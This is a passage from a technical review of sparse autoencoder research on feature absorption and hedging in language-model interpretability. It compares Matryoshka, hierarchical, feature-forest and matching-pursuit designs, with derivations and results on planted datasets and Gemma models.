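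The decoder offset helps explain why the independent feature stayed out of the latent. *Feature Hedging* describes a similar experiment with two independent features and one latent. The latent represented one feature perfectly, and the offset contained the other at a strength of 0.2, equal to that feature's probability. The paper suggests thinking of the offset as a latent that is always on, and therefore as a parent of every feature.

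Hedging doesn't require nesting either. When the two features were only positively correlated, the latent mixed in some of the second feature at an L1 coefficient of 0.001, but not at 0.1. A latent that mixes in the second feature would also fire when that feature appears alone, which a large enough penalty discourages. When the features were negatively correlated, the latent included a negative amount of the second feature, and a larger penalty did not prevent this. In both cases, an SAE with two latents recovered the correct features.

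Adding latents reduces hedging but tends to increase absorption. The inner prefixes of a Matryoshka SAE are small dictionaries, so they reduce absorption but increase hedging.

### Hedging in language models

*Feature Hedging* tests for hedging in SAEs for Gemma 2 2B by adding 64 latents to a trained SAE and continuing training. If an existing latent had mixed in a feature that now has its own latent, the existing latent's decoder direction should lose that component. The paper measures how far the old decoder directions move along the new ones, and subtracts the movement along random directions. Absorption should not affect the result, because it changes the parent's encoder but not its decoder.

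By this measure, hedging was far more severe in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer, but it was still present at 65,536, the largest size tested.

In one case, the experimenters added a single latent to an SAE with 8,192 latents, and the new latent responded to links to CSS files (style sheets) in web pages. The existing latent that lost the most of the new latent's direction responded to "rel", an HTML attribute used in links to several kinds of file, including style sheets. The "rel" latent looks like a parent that had mixed in a common child.

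The absorption rate can't detect such a mixture, because a tilted parent latent still fires whenever the parent is present. But steering the language model with that latent would add some of the child concept along with the parent. If the child sometimes appears without the parent, the latent may also fire on the child alone.

### When the tilt is small

The tilt depends on how often the parent appears without the child:

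| Share of the parent's inputs that contain the child | Tilt of a lone latent |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.6° |
| 5% | 3.0° |
| 20% | 13.3° |
| 50% | 31.7° |

*Broken Latents* makes the same point, that the problem should be less severe if the parent is much more common alone than with any given child. The total tilt also stays small when a parent has many rare children. With 100 children, each present in 1 per cent of the parent's inputs and never together, it is only about 6 degrees. A first letter is probably closer to this case than to the planted examples, because many different words share it. A parent with one or two dominant children would be a harder test.

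These figures assume that parent and child are equally strong. For a parent of strength a and a child of strength b, the formula becomes

tan 2θ = 2ab p₁₁ / (a²(p₁₀ + p₁₁) − b²p₁₁).

A commenter on Nabeshima's post worried that an SAE might learn a strong child before its parent. In the commenter's example, the parent has strength 2 and probability 0.3, and the child has strength 10 and probability 0.15. The only latent in the inner prefix then tilts 78 degrees away from the parent's direction p, to within half a degree of 2p + 10c, where c is the child's direction. The inner prefix has therefore learned a child latent that absorbs the parent. The parent's own latent must come later in the list, where every prefix that contains it also contains the child's latent, so it can stay off when the child is present without increasing the loss.

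The switch happens when the child contributes more squared length than the parent, that is, when b²p₁₁ > a²(p₁₀ + p₁₁). If the child is 8.3 times as strong, as the cosine for "short" suggested, it must be present in more than about 1.5 per cent of the parent's inputs. A single word may well be rarer than that among words with the same first letter, though a very common word may not be.

To extend the threshold in *HiPACE* to Matryoshka SAEs, Zhang also has to assume that the lone first latent lies exactly along a family's shared direction. The SAE then keeps each child's distinctive part only when λ is below α². For three active children and α² = 0.25, the cutoff falls from 0.375 in an ordinary SAE to 0.25. Nested training would make it easier for a family to collapse onto its shared direction, which is what Zhang means by absorption. But as Zhang acknowledges, the planted data don't guarantee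 that the first latent lies along that direction.

### Balancing the prefixes

In a full Matryoshka SAE, the outer prefix limits the tilt. When the parent appears alone, a tilted latent produces some of the child direction by mistake, and the child's latent can't subtract it because activations can't be negative. The outer reconstruction therefore has an error too. If we give the inner prefix a weight β and the outer prefix a weight of 1, the best tilt without a penalty satisfies

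tan 2θ = (2β / (1 + β)) × (p₁₁ / p₁₀).

In the running example, the tilt falls from 13.3 degrees for a lone latent to 7.0 degrees at β = 1 and 2.9 degrees at β = 0.25. (At β = 1, this holds while the child is present in less than a third of the parent's inputs. Above that, a strongly tilted inner latent does better if the outer latent fires only when the child is absent.)

A smaller β also allows more absorption. Under an L1 penalty, the best absorption fraction is approximately

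δ = λ(1 + β) / (2β),

as long as this is small. Hedging makes the parent's encoder respond positively to the child, while absorption makes it subtract the child. *Feature Hedging* proposes choosing the weights so that the two effects cancel.

The paper tested this on one parent with a probability of 0.25 and three children, each present in 15 per cent of the parent's inputs. The inner prefix had one latent, and training started from the correct dictionary. With β = 0, which makes the model an ordinary SAE, the parent's encoder acquired negative components of the children. When only the inner loss could change the parent's latent, these components were positive. At β = 0.25, they nearly vanished.

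A single weight can't balance absorption and hedging for children with different frequencies. When the children were present in 2, 20 and 50 per cent of the parent's inputs, the best compromise was β = 0.17, but the SAE still slightly absorbed the parent into the rarest child's latent and the parent's latent hedged slightly towards the most common child. The two formulas explain why. The tilt grows with the child's frequency, but the absorption fraction doesn't depend on it because the saving and the added error occur on the same inputs. *Feature Hedging* suggests learning a separate weight for each latent, but leaves this to future work.

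The SAEs trained on Gemma 2 2B in the paper had five prefixes, from 128 to 32,768 latents, and each prefix had a fixed fraction of the weight of the next longer one. A fraction of 0.75, which gave the shortest prefix a weight of about 0.32, worked best on several measures, including how well a single latent could classify a concept, and absorption stayed low. But larger weights on the short prefixes did better on one test of whether removing a few latents can eliminate a spurious correlation, such as that between profession and gender. A fraction of 0.75 did better on a closely related test, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

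### Use in public releases

Large public collections of SAEs now use nested training. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes JumpReLU SAEs for every layer of five Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. An L0 penalty pushes the number of active latents towards a target. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* adds that training used "a version of Matryoshka loss" because earlier work had found that it reduced absorption. Google DeepMind (2025) also highlighted the technique when it released the collection that December.

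The technical paper reports reconstruction, firing frequencies and automated interpretability scores, but not absorption rates. It lists as an open problem whether Matryoshka SAEs help with feature splitting. Users therefore can't assume that a latent in this collection has no gaps.

Another part of the training recipe could even cause some absorption. McDougall and colleagues added a penalty on latents that fire often, and found that an aggressive version could eliminate every latent that fires on more than 10 per cent of tokens. No single latent can then cover a concept that is more common than that. The parent concept in the running example is present in 25 per cent of inputs, so its latent would have to miss more than half of those cases, or several latents would have to split them.

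A smaller release, *a bunch of matryoshka saes*, covers Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 1B. The SAEs have 32,768 latents and the same five prefix lengths as the balancing experiment. The release reports L0 and explained variance, but not absorption. The shortest prefix is much narrower than the model's activation vectors, which makes the most common features easier to study but also makes hedging more likely. The release warns about this and gives the example of an early latent that responds very noisily to prepositions and subordinating conjunctions. Its developers let the losses of longer prefixes affect the latents in shorter ones because those losses pull towards absorption, which had partly offset the hedging in planted data.

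## Building the hierarchy or a step-by-step search into the encoder

A Matryoshka SAE can still represent the absorbed code, but that code has a higher loss. Other designs change the encoder, which changes which codes are possible. The simplest change is to let a child's latent fire only if its parent's latent does.

Under this rule, an SAE that silences the parent's latent on p + c loses the child's latent too. It then outputs nothing, with a squared error of 2. Any code that uses the child's latent therefore has two active latents on this input, and an L0 penalty no longer rewards a silent parent. But the rule doesn't say how much of the parent direction the child's latent may carry. With a unit-norm decoder, the family of partly absorbed codes looks like this on p + c:

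| δ | Parent's activation | Active latents | L1 | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 2.00 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 1.62 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 2 | 1.45 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 2 | 1.42 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The first four rows have the same L0 penalty, and the fourth has the lowest L1 penalty of the four. In that row, the parent's latent fires on every child, but too faintly for a detector with any reasonable threshold to catch. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) uses the term soft absorption for cases where both latents fire but a stronger child weakens the parent.

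An SAE's activation function can limit how well a built-in hierarchy works. In a TopK SAE, an unrelated latent may push a weakly active parent latent out of the top k, which also turns off the child. In a JumpReLU SAE, the child can fire only if the parent's activation stays above the parent's threshold.

The rule also has no effect if the latents end up in the wrong positions. If the parent position holds the joint direction and the child position holds p − c, scaled to length 1, then the parent alone needs both latents and p + c needs only one. This reversed code uses fewer latents on average than the separate code when the child is present in more than half of the parent's inputs. In the running example the child is present less often than that, so the reversed code uses more latents on average, 0.45 compared with 0.30 for the separate code.

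So each design needs something else to hold δ down, and some way to get the right concepts into the right positions.

### A small SAE inside each latent

Muchane, Richardson and colleagues build the rule into the architecture in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*. They start with an ordinary TopK SAE, whose latents are the parents, and attach a small SAE to each one. The small SAE runs only when its parent is among the 32 active latents. Its input is the activation vector projected down to 4 or 8 dimensions, and it keeps only the strongest of its 16 or 64 sublatents. The output is

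x̂ = Σ (z_j d_j + U_j g_j(V_j x)), summed over the active parents j,

where z_j and d_j are the parent's activation and decoder direction, V_j projects the input down, g_j is the small SAE and U_j projects its output back up.

The design follows work by Park and colleagues on how language models represent categories. They found that the vector for "corgi" is roughly a "dog" vector plus a vector for what distinguishes corgis from other dogs. This sum has the form p + c, which suggests that the parent should write p and the sublatent should write c. But the architecture doesn't prevent the sublatent's output from including p.

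The loss does that by adding the error of the parents' reconstruction alone, with a weight of 0.1, to the full reconstruction error. On p + c the parents output (1 − δ)p, so their error is 1 + δ², and absorption adds 0.1δ² to the loss. The training objective also has an L1 term with a coefficient of 0.001. If that term applies to the active latents, the best δ for features of strength 1 is about 0.001 / (2 × 0.1), or 0.005. Muchane and colleagues scaled every input to length 1, so individual features would be weaker and δ larger, perhaps 0.03. The parents' error term also tilts the parent's latent towards the child, as in a Matryoshka SAE, but at a weight of 0.1 the tilt in the running example is only 1.3 degrees.

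This protection applies only to pairs that training has arranged as parent and sublatent. If "starts with S" and "short" both become top-level latents, training rewards absorption between them just as it would in an ordinary TopK SAE.

Muchane and colleagues tested the design on layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, using activations from Wikipedia articles in many languages. On the first-letter task it had less absorption than a plain TopK SAE, and absorption grew more slowly as the dictionary got wider. They also compared the eight strongest latents on the last token of a sentence with those on the last token of its translation. For English and French, an average of 8.4 latents appeared in only one of the two sets, compared with 9.8 for the plain SAE (the maximum is 16). The learned groups of parents and sublatents look sensible, though a sublatent isn't always a type of its parent, as a corgi is a type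 of dog. For example, a parent for marriage has a sublatent for divorce, and one for the Bay Area has a sublatent for Stanford.

Grandien and colleagues were less impressed after training the same architecture on image embeddings from CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions, and from two other image encoders. Parent and child latents fired together, as the architecture requires, but their activation strengths were poorly correlated. Grandien and colleagues concluded that soft absorption persists.

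That conclusion seems to contradict the estimate of a small δ, but the correlation is hard to interpret. If the strengths of parent and child vary independently and by the same amount, the separate code has a correlation of zero, although it has no absorption. With δ at 0.5, the parent's activation is a − 0.5b and the correlation is about −0.45. A clearly negative value would be a sign of soft absorption, but a correct dictionary would give a value near zero on such data. Another of their measures, how often the parent's activation is at least as large as the child's, has a similar problem. If the child is 8.3 times as strong as the parent, as the cosine for "short" suggested, even the separate code fails it every time.

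Their other finding is harder to dismiss. They scored each latent by how similar the images that activate it are, assuming that examples of a specific concept are more alike than examples of a general one. Almost none of the children scored as more specific than their parents, and the latents' scores were close to those of random selections of images. The text examples look much better, but these image results show that an SAE can obey the firing rule perfectly without learning a meaningful hierarchy.

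### Why firing together is not enough

Cao and colleagues make this point about pairs of latents in general. A common way to look for parent-child pairs in a trained SAE is to measure activation coverage, the share of the child's firings on which the candidate parent also fires. They show two ways an unrelated pair can score close to 100 per cent.

A latent that fires very often can look like the parent of many others. In an SAE for GPT-2 small, latent 3098 fired on about 20 per cent of tokens and had no apparent meaning. Many specific latents had perfect coverage with it, so they looked like its children.

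The other is a parent that fires weakly where it shouldn't. Latent 1343 responds mainly to time words such as "today" and "morning". Coverage assigned it three children, two of them for more specific time expressions. The third responds to "Republican", "Democrat" and similar words, on which latent 1343 has a low but positive activation.

To exclude such pairs, Cao and colleagues add a reconstruction condition. They train a linear probe to detect when the child fires and use it to estimate d*, the direction of the child concept in activation space. A pair's score is the smaller of the cosines between d* and the two latents' decoder directions, so it is high only when both latents help reconstruct the child concept. The political latent and latent 1343 score much lower as a pair than the two time latents.

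The condition distinguishes related pairs from unrelated ones, but it doesn't distinguish the separate code from the absorbed code. If d* is the direction of the whole input p + c, the parent's decoder direction has a cosine of 0.71 with d* in both codes. The child's cosine is 0.71 in the separate code and 1 in the absorbed code. The smaller of the parent's and child's cosines is therefore 0.71 for every δ.

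The score also depends on the probe. In planted data with fixed strengths, the child's own coordinate separates its inputs perfectly, so a fully trained probe would point along c. Even the true parent would then score 0. A cruder probe, the average child input minus the average of all other inputs, would give the true parent 0.62 in the running example. True parents scored well with Cao and colleagues' probes, so those probes evidently retain some of the parent direction.

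### A tree of latents with a layered loss

Their *Tree SAE* combines the firing rule with a loss meant to satisfy the reconstruction condition. It divides the latents into layers, and gives each latent below the top layer one parent in some earlier layer. A latent's activation is set to zero whenever its parent's is. Latents can also hang from an imaginary root that is always on, which leaves them free to fire. The loss is

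L = Σ ‖x − (x̂₁ + … + x̂_l)‖², summed over the layers l,

where x̂_l is the output of layer l. This is the Matryoshka loss with layers as prefixes.

With the parent in the first layer and the child in the second, the first layer's error on p + c is again 1 + δ². A TopK rule keeps the SAE sparse, so no L1 term favours a larger δ, and the best value is zero. The layered loss therefore determines δ here, not the firing rule. It also causes the same hedging as in a Matryoshka SAE.

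Cao and colleagues prove a related result for inputs that contain the child concept. The ordinary loss allows the child's latent to do all the reconstruction while its supposed parent latent points in an irrelevant direction. Their layered loss rules this out, but in their simplified analysis it is lowest when the parent's latent points directly at the child concept and the child's latent contributes nothing. The analysis omits inputs where the parent concept appears without the child, which are what keep the parent's latent general.

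The tree changes during training because a child whose parent rarely fires would also rarely fire, and would learn almost nothing. Every few thousand steps, the method adds up the reconstruction loss on the inputs where each parent fires and divides children among the parents so that each child's share of this loss is as large as possible. If two parents have totals of 6 and 2 and there are four children to place, the first gets three and the second gets one. Only dead latents move. The method assigns them to parents with reconstruction error left to reduce, without comparing concepts, and they then learn whatever is missing under their new parent.

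On layer 5 of GPT-2 small, at the main dictionary size of 24,576 latents with 32 to 80 active, the Tree SAE had much less absorption than a TopK SAE and about as much as a Matryoshka SAE. This similarity suggests that most of the benefit comes from the loss that the Tree and Matryoshka SAEs share. With a smaller dictionary of 6,144 latents, the Tree SAE had less absorption than the Matryoshka SAE. The Tree SAE also reconstructed activations better than both, and more of its explicit links met the reconstruction condition than did links inferred from the other SAEs.

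Some of its pairs still violated the condition, and it left more latents dead than other designs. Each latent also has only one parent, so if the "short" latent is a child of "starts with S", the firing rule doesn't stop it from absorbing "adjective".

### Learning the links between separate dictionaries

In *From Atoms to Trees*, Luo, Zhan and colleagues (2026) take a looser approach, which they call a feature forest. They train four JumpReLU SAEs together, with 2,048, 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384 latents. Each has to reconstruct the input by itself, under its own L0 penalty. Most latents in each SAE have a parent in the next smaller one, but a child can fire without its parent.

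Training ties the levels together in two ways. A constraint loss, with a weight of 0.01, penalises the squared difference between a parent's output and the sum of its children's outputs. Also, 5 per cent of the time, training replaces the parent's output with that sum in the reconstruction from the parent's own SAE. Every 5,000 steps, training reassigns each latent to the parent whose encoder direction is most similar to its own, but leaves the fifth of latents with the weakest matches without a parent.

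The constraint can fail to prevent absorption. Suppose the smaller SAE has a latent that writes p, and the larger SAE has one latent for the parent and one for the child. If both are linked to the smaller SAE's latent, their outputs on p + c sum to p + c for any value of δ. The constraint therefore doesn't distinguish the separate code from the absorbed one, and the larger SAE's L0 penalty still favours absorption.

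It does help if only the larger SAE's parent latent has the link. That latent writes (1 − δ)p on p + c, which differs from p by δp, so the constraint adds 0.01δ² to the loss and the random replacements add 0.05δ² on average. Silencing the parent's latent completely would add 0.06, so it would no longer reduce the total loss when λ is below 0.06. The forest therefore resists absorption best when "short" is not placed under "starts with S".

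Training on layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B, with about 50 active latents per level, nonetheless gave clearly less absorption in the larger SAEs. The scores here count partial absorption, and lower is better:

| Latents | Separately trained SAEs | Feature forest |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 0.012 | 0.017 |
| 4,096 | 0.026 | 0.019 |
| 8,192 | 0.099 | 0.049 |
| 16,384 | 0.156 | 0.078 |

Explained variance was nearly identical in the two columns. Luo and colleagues did not set out to reduce absorption, and their ablations measured only how well parents and children fire together, so it isn't clear which part of the method reduced absorption. Removing the constraint had the largest effect on the measure they did use, raising the average mismatch between a parent's firing and that of its children from 21.3 with the full method to 29.7. Removing the replacements raised it to about 22, requiring every latent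 to have a parent raised it to 24.0, and fixing the links early in training raised it to 24.2.

The links don't guarantee that a parent fires whenever its child does. When a child fired, its parent fired 77 per cent of the time, compared with 66 per cent for links drawn afterwards between separately trained SAEs. In a layer of Qwen3-4B, the figures were 35 and 31 per cent. The smaller SAEs might provide better detectors for general concepts, because absorption is rare in them, though hedging is more likely.

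### Choosing latents one at a time

Costa, Fel and colleagues don't build any hierarchy into their SAE. In *From Flat to Hierarchical*, they replace the usual encoder with matching pursuit, a search method that Mallat and Zhang published in 1993:

1. Start with the whole input as the remainder.
2. Take the dot product of the remainder with every decoder direction, and choose the latent with the largest.
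3. Use that dot product as the latent's activation, and subtract what the latent writes from the remainder.
4. Repeat until the remainder is small enough or the allowed steps run out.

*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), a companion paper, restates that after each step of this search, the remainder is at right angles to the latent just chosen, and the squared error has fallen by the square of that latent's activation. Each step therefore picks the latent that removes the most error.

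The separate dictionary has directions p and c. On the input p + c, both dot products are 1. If the search picks p first, the remainder is c, so it picks c in the second step and finishes. With the absorbed dictionary, the dot product is 1 for p and 1.41 for the joint direction. The search picks the joint direction, which leaves no remainder, so it stops after one step and the parent's latent doesn't fire. On p alone, the search takes one step with either dictionary and picks the latent for p.

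Like a tied SAE, matching pursuit uses a single direction per latent. It can still represent the absorbed code because a latent fires only if part of the input is left for it to reconstruct, so the parent's latent doesn't need an encoder that subtracts the child.

Whether training favours absorption depends on the number of steps. Suppose the child's latent is tilted from c towards p. The squared error on p + c is:

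| Tilt | After one step | After two steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0° (separate) | 1 | 0 |
| 15° | 0.50 | 0.034 |
| 22.5° | 0.29 | 0.043 |
| 30° | 0.13 | 0.034 |
| 45° (absorbed) | 0 | 0 |

With one step, every increase in the tilt lowers the error, so a tight limit rewards absorption as it does in a TopK SAE. With two steps, the separate code and the absorbed code both reconstruct the input exactly, and every tilt between them gives a higher error. An SAE that reaches the separate code would then stay there, which isn't true of ordinary SAEs under an L1 penalty. But the loss is no lower for the separate code than for the absorbed one, and an SAE that started near the absorbed code would stay near it.

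Varying strengths break the tie in favour of the separate code, which can still rebuild every input exactly in two steps.

The search is more likely to miss a weak parent. On p + 8.3c, the separate dictionary's first step picks c, and the search reaches p only after it has dealt with every stronger feature of the token. If the steps run out, p is among the first features to be left out.

### Matching pursuit on a planted tree and on real models

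Costa and colleagues tested the method on 20 planted features in 20 dimensions, adapted from the tree Bussmann and colleagues used for Matryoshka SAEs. Three of the 11 parents have three children each. Exactly one parent is active in each input, and a child is also active in 36 per cent of inputs. Feature strengths vary around 1.5 with a standard deviation of 0.25. Costa and colleagues also varied the correlation between features at the same level of the tree, to see whether an SAE could keep siblings similar without mixing them with their parents.

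An ordinary ReLU SAE and a BatchTopK SAE learned absorbed codes. A Matryoshka SAE sometimes avoided absorption, but gave siblings negative overlaps that the planted features didn't have. Matching pursuit recovered every feature and every activation exactly when the correlation was 0 or 0.3. At 0.6 it only partly recovered the similarities between siblings, and at 0.9 it lost most of them but still separated parents from children.

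This is good evidence that the search can find the separate code, but weaker evidence that it would do so when the loss rewards absorption, because the experiment mostly removed that reward. The search had no fixed number of steps and continued until the remainder's length fell below 0.05 or the set of active latents stopped changing. With these strengths, and assuming activations can't be negative, an absorbed dictionary would leave a squared error of about 0.05 on inputs with a child. The separate dictionary leaves none, so the separate code had the lower loss.

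The other SAEs had to meet a target of 1.36 active latents per input, which is the average the separate code needs. The absorbed code needs only 1. Training adjusted the ReLU SAE's L1 penalty to reach the target, and any such penalty rewards absorption. The BatchTopK budget was too small for the separate code in roughly half of the batches, because some batches contain more children than others. A fairer comparison would limit matching pursuit to one step on some inputs, or give a tied SAE no sparsity target.

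On real models, Costa and colleagues capped the number of steps, for example at 5 for embeddings of images and captions and at 100 for a small language model trained on TinyStories. On four vision models, matching pursuit reconstructed activations more accurately than the other SAEs at the same number of active latents. Its latents overlapped more across the whole dictionary, but those that fired together on an input overlapped less.

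Costa and colleagues see this as a sign of hierarchical structure, in which only features at the same level overlap. But an absorbed pair would produce the same pattern, because the latents for p and the joint direction have a cosine of 0.71 and never fire together. In a separate pair, the cosine is zero. We can't tell from the overlap figures alone whether the SAE has learned similar siblings or absorbed parents.

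Evidence on which latents fire together suggests that matching pursuit SAEs absorb parent concepts. Grandien and colleagues looked for pairs in which one latent nearly always fires when another does. They found no hierarchy of such pairs in a matching pursuit SAE for CLIP, whereas a plain TopK SAE had one with about 2,100 latents. Their search would have detected a parent latent that stayed on with its children. An SAE that had learned no general concepts would also give an empty result, but Cao and colleagues found more absorption with matching pursuit than with TopK on GPT-2 small.

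### What each design needs to know, and what it costs

None of these methods requires a list of which concepts belong under which. They differ in how much of the hierarchy's shape someone has to choose before training:

| Design | Chosen in advance | Learned in training | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small SAE in each latent | Number of parents, children per parent, two levels | Which concepts fill the positions | Under 2% more than the parents alone |
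| Tree SAE | Number of layers, latents and active latents in each | Concepts and links | Under 3 GPU-hours for 24,576 latents on GPT-2 small |
| Feature forest | Number and size of levels, target L0, share without parents | Concepts and links | About 6 hours for four levels on Gemma 2 2B |
| Matching pursuit | Step limit or acceptable error | Concepts only | One pass over the dictionary per step |

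The times in the table come from different models, amounts of data and code, so they give only a rough idea of scale.

The first design adds little computation because most of its small SAEs don't run on any given token. With 16,384 parents and 2,304-dimensional inputs, the top-level encoder needs about 38 million multiplications per token. The 32 small SAEs that run, with 16 sublatents and 4 dimensions each, add about 0.6 million. Across all parents, the small SAEs add 262,144 sublatents to the dictionary. An ordinary SAE of that total size would need about 17 times as much encoder computation. The drawback is that every parent gets the same number of children, regardless of how many it needs.

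Matching pursuit is at the other extreme. An ordinary encoder compares the input with the dictionary once, but a 100-step search makes 100 comparisons, unless the program stores the dot products between all pairs of latents and uses them to update the first comparison. But users can change the number of steps after training, and more steps never increase the error. A TopK SAE often gets worse when it uses more latents than it was trained with.

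A Tree SAE needs the most detailed plan, because each layer has its own limit on active latents. If the first layer's limit is too low, general concepts have to compete for slots, and when a parent doesn't get one, its children can't activate either. Cao and colleagues set these limits by first training Matryoshka SAEs and copying how many latents were active in each part. For a total of 32 active latents, this gave 26 to the first layer and 6 to the second.

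## Testing the incentive and the remedies on larger planted dictionaries

Most of the planted experiments so far used only a few features, nearly at right angles to each other, and the SAE had a latent for each. A language model has far more features than dimensions, many of them are active at once, and no SAE has a latent for every one. Two larger planted datasets are closer to these conditions. On the first, SAEs trained with an L1 penalty learned neither the separate code nor the absorbed one. The second, which arranges most of its features in trees, was used to compare several SAE designs.

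### 256 features in 64 dimensions

Plascencia ran an experiment that Levine's collection of open problems had specified. The data contain 256 features with random directions in 64 dimensions. The features form 128 pairs. The nesting fraction γ is the share of pairs that consist of a parent and a child, and the features in the other pairs are independent. An independent feature has a strength between 1 and 2 when it appears. It appears in one of every 32 inputs, so the average input at γ = 0 contains eight features.

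The SAEs have ReLU encoders, unit-norm decoders and an L1 penalty. The full design has 11 values of γ, five penalty weights, three dictionary sizes (128, 256 and 512 latents) and 20 random starting points for each combination, for 3,300 runs in total. Plascencia completed 200 of them under the specified protocol, in which every training step uses all 262,144 samples. A second set of runs covered the full design with minibatches (small random subsets of the samples), which is the usual way to train SAEs and was about 64 times faster.

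A run counts as a recovery if every feature has its own latent whose cosine with that feature is at least 0.95. A latent counts as merging two features if it lies within 0.05 of some combination of them and has a cosine of at most 0.9 with each.

None of the runs in either set recovered the dictionary, and none contained a merged latent. (With 128 latents, full recovery was impossible anyway.) The reconstructions were nearly perfect, but the codes were 10 to 28 times as dense as the true ones. These are some of the results from the 200 runs:

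| γ | λ | Latents | Median cosine between a feature and its closest latent | Features active | Latents active |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 256 | 0.58 | 8 | 123 |
| 0.5 | 0.0001 | 256 | 0.47 | 6 | 80 |
| 0.5 | 0.003 | 256 | 0.73 | 6 | 115 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 256 | 0.47 | 4 | 115 |
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 512 | 0.71 | 6 | 120 |

Only 0.42 per cent of the features in these runs had a matching latent. Doubling the training time in the third row's setting raised the median cosine from 0.727 to 0.729, so the SAEs were not simply slow to converge.

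### A failed control

These runs show that comparing the losses of two codes can fail to predict what an SAE will learn, because training can end at neither code. But as Plascencia acknowledges, they don't show that training missed the lowest loss. The theorem that favours merging covers only two features, and nobody has worked out the best dictionary for 256 features and a ReLU encoder.

The number of active latents does suggest that the encoders performed badly. In 64 dimensions, any exact code can be replaced by one that uses at most 64 latents and has the same L1 cost or less. The SAEs with 256 latents used between 75 and 123 on average, so their codes were probably not the cheapest available even for their own dictionaries. (This count includes very faint activations.)

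The experiment is also a poor test of nesting because the SAEs failed even without it, unlike in the four-feature experiment. The best setting at γ = 0 matched 4.6 per cent of the features, and the best at γ = 1 matched 4.5 per cent.

Crowding is one likely reason. At γ = 0, the average squared length of an input is about 18.7. A random direction in 64 dimensions therefore has a typical dot product of √(18.7/64) ≈ 0.54 with the input, while a feature that is present may have a strength of only 1. If the encoder used the true directions with a threshold of 1, about eight of the 248 absent features would exceed it by chance, which is as many as are actually present.

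But some kinds of SAE can recover features despite crowding. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, planted 3,200 independent features in 100 dimensions, with 20 active on average. Interference was about half the strength of a typical feature, compared with about a third in Plascencia's data. When all features were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9 per cent of them at a looser cosine threshold of 0.8. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered almost none, although they explained about 67 per cent of the variance. When some features were much rarer than others, TopK recovered 43 per cent and the rest recovered 7 to 9 per cent. Plascencia's result may therefore be specific to plain L1 SAEs, or at least may not apply to TopK.

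Plascencia's definitions could also have missed a lot of absorption. For a parent and child at right angles, a child's latent counts as recovered if δ is below 0.33, as merged if δ is above 0.48, and as neither in between. Both strengths range from 1 to 2, so the parent can be as little as half as strong as the child. This means δ can reach 0.5 without worsening reconstruction. An SAE that absorbed this much would barely meet the definition of merging, and any other contamination of its latents could disqualify it.

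Finally, nesting made the children rarer. A nested child appears only when its own random draw and its parent's both succeed, so it appears in one input out of 1,024 instead of one in 32. The L1 saving from absorption is proportional to this rate, so at the same λ and similar strengths the saving is about 50 times smaller than in the running example. Plascencia proposes a control that keeps the children's frequency the same.

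### A planted dictionary made of trees

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso designed SynthSAEBench to be large but less crowded. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. About 34 are active per input, and interference is only about a fifth of a typical feature's strength. Of the features, 10,880 form 128 trees, each with one root, four children, 16 grandchildren and 64 great-grandchildren. The other 5,504 belong to no tree. Siblings never appear together, and weak random correlations link features across the dataset. The generator raises the children's sampling rates to make up for the inputs on which their parents are absent, which avoids most of the rarity problem in Plascencia's data.

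One of the settings makes absorption easier because a child's strength scales in proportion to its parent's. A single latent can then fit both fairly well, since the ratio of their strengths varies only with the child's own randomness.

The standard test uses SAEs with 4,096 latents, a quarter of the number of features, because SAEs for language models presumably also have too few latents to represent every feature. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five SAE designs at L0 values from 15 to 45, with five random seeds for each, and scored them in two main ways. For F1, they matched each latent to the feature closest to its decoder direction and tested how well the latent detected that feature. For the other score, they paired latents with features one to one and averaged the cosine similarities between their directions.

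| Design | Match to planted features | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka | Best on both scores; F1 peaks near 0.88 | Poor |
| BatchTopK and JumpReLU | Intermediate and similar to each other | Intermediate |
| Matching pursuit | Poor | Best |
| L1 | Generally poor | Generally poor |

Logistic regression probes, trained with labels on the 4,096 most common features, reached an average F1 of 0.974. So the activation vectors contained the information, but none of the SAEs fully recovered it. As L0 rose, recall improved and precision fell, as in SAEs for language models.

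### How much of the gap is absorption?

F1 and the average cosine aren't specific to absorption, but we can calculate what full absorption would do to the cosines. Suppose all features have equal strength and each latent contains its own feature and all of that feature's ancestors. A latent's cosine with its own feature is then 1/√2 for a child, 1/√3 for a grandchild and 1/2 for a great-grandchild. The 4,096 most common features consist of 128 roots, 512 children, 2,048 grandchildren and 1,408 great-grandchildren, so the average cosine would be about 0.58.

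In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) trained 35 SAEs of the same five designs on this dataset, and their average cosines ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. The best of them must have avoided full absorption for many features. The low scores are harder to interpret because hedging and interference also lower the cosine, and having four features for every latent strongly encourages hedging.

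Separating these causes would require turning off the parent–child rule while keeping every feature's frequency the same, which none of the published variations does. One variation uses deeper trees, with two children per feature and six levels below the root, which puts 16,256 of the 16,384 features into trees. The ranking of the designs stayed the same. Stronger correlations between features slightly reduced F1. When feature strengths varied widely, L1 SAEs had the best average cosine of any design, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso could not explain.

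The dataset may also suit Matryoshka SAEs unusually well. Their shortest prefix had 128 latents, and the dataset's 128 roots are also its 128 most common features. The prefix therefore has just enough room for the roots, and training strongly favors representing them there, while most of their children have to go in later prefixes. Nested training protects parents best under this arrangement, but nobody knows which prefix lengths would produce it in a language model.

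Korznikov and colleagues got a different ranking on the same dataset, with the training settings from their own planted experiment:

| Design | Cosine, k = 20 | Explained variance, k = 20 | Cosine, k = 100 | Explained variance, k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.644 | 0.897 | 0.825 | 0.947 |
| JumpReLU | 0.441 | 0.844 | 0.499 | 0.889 |
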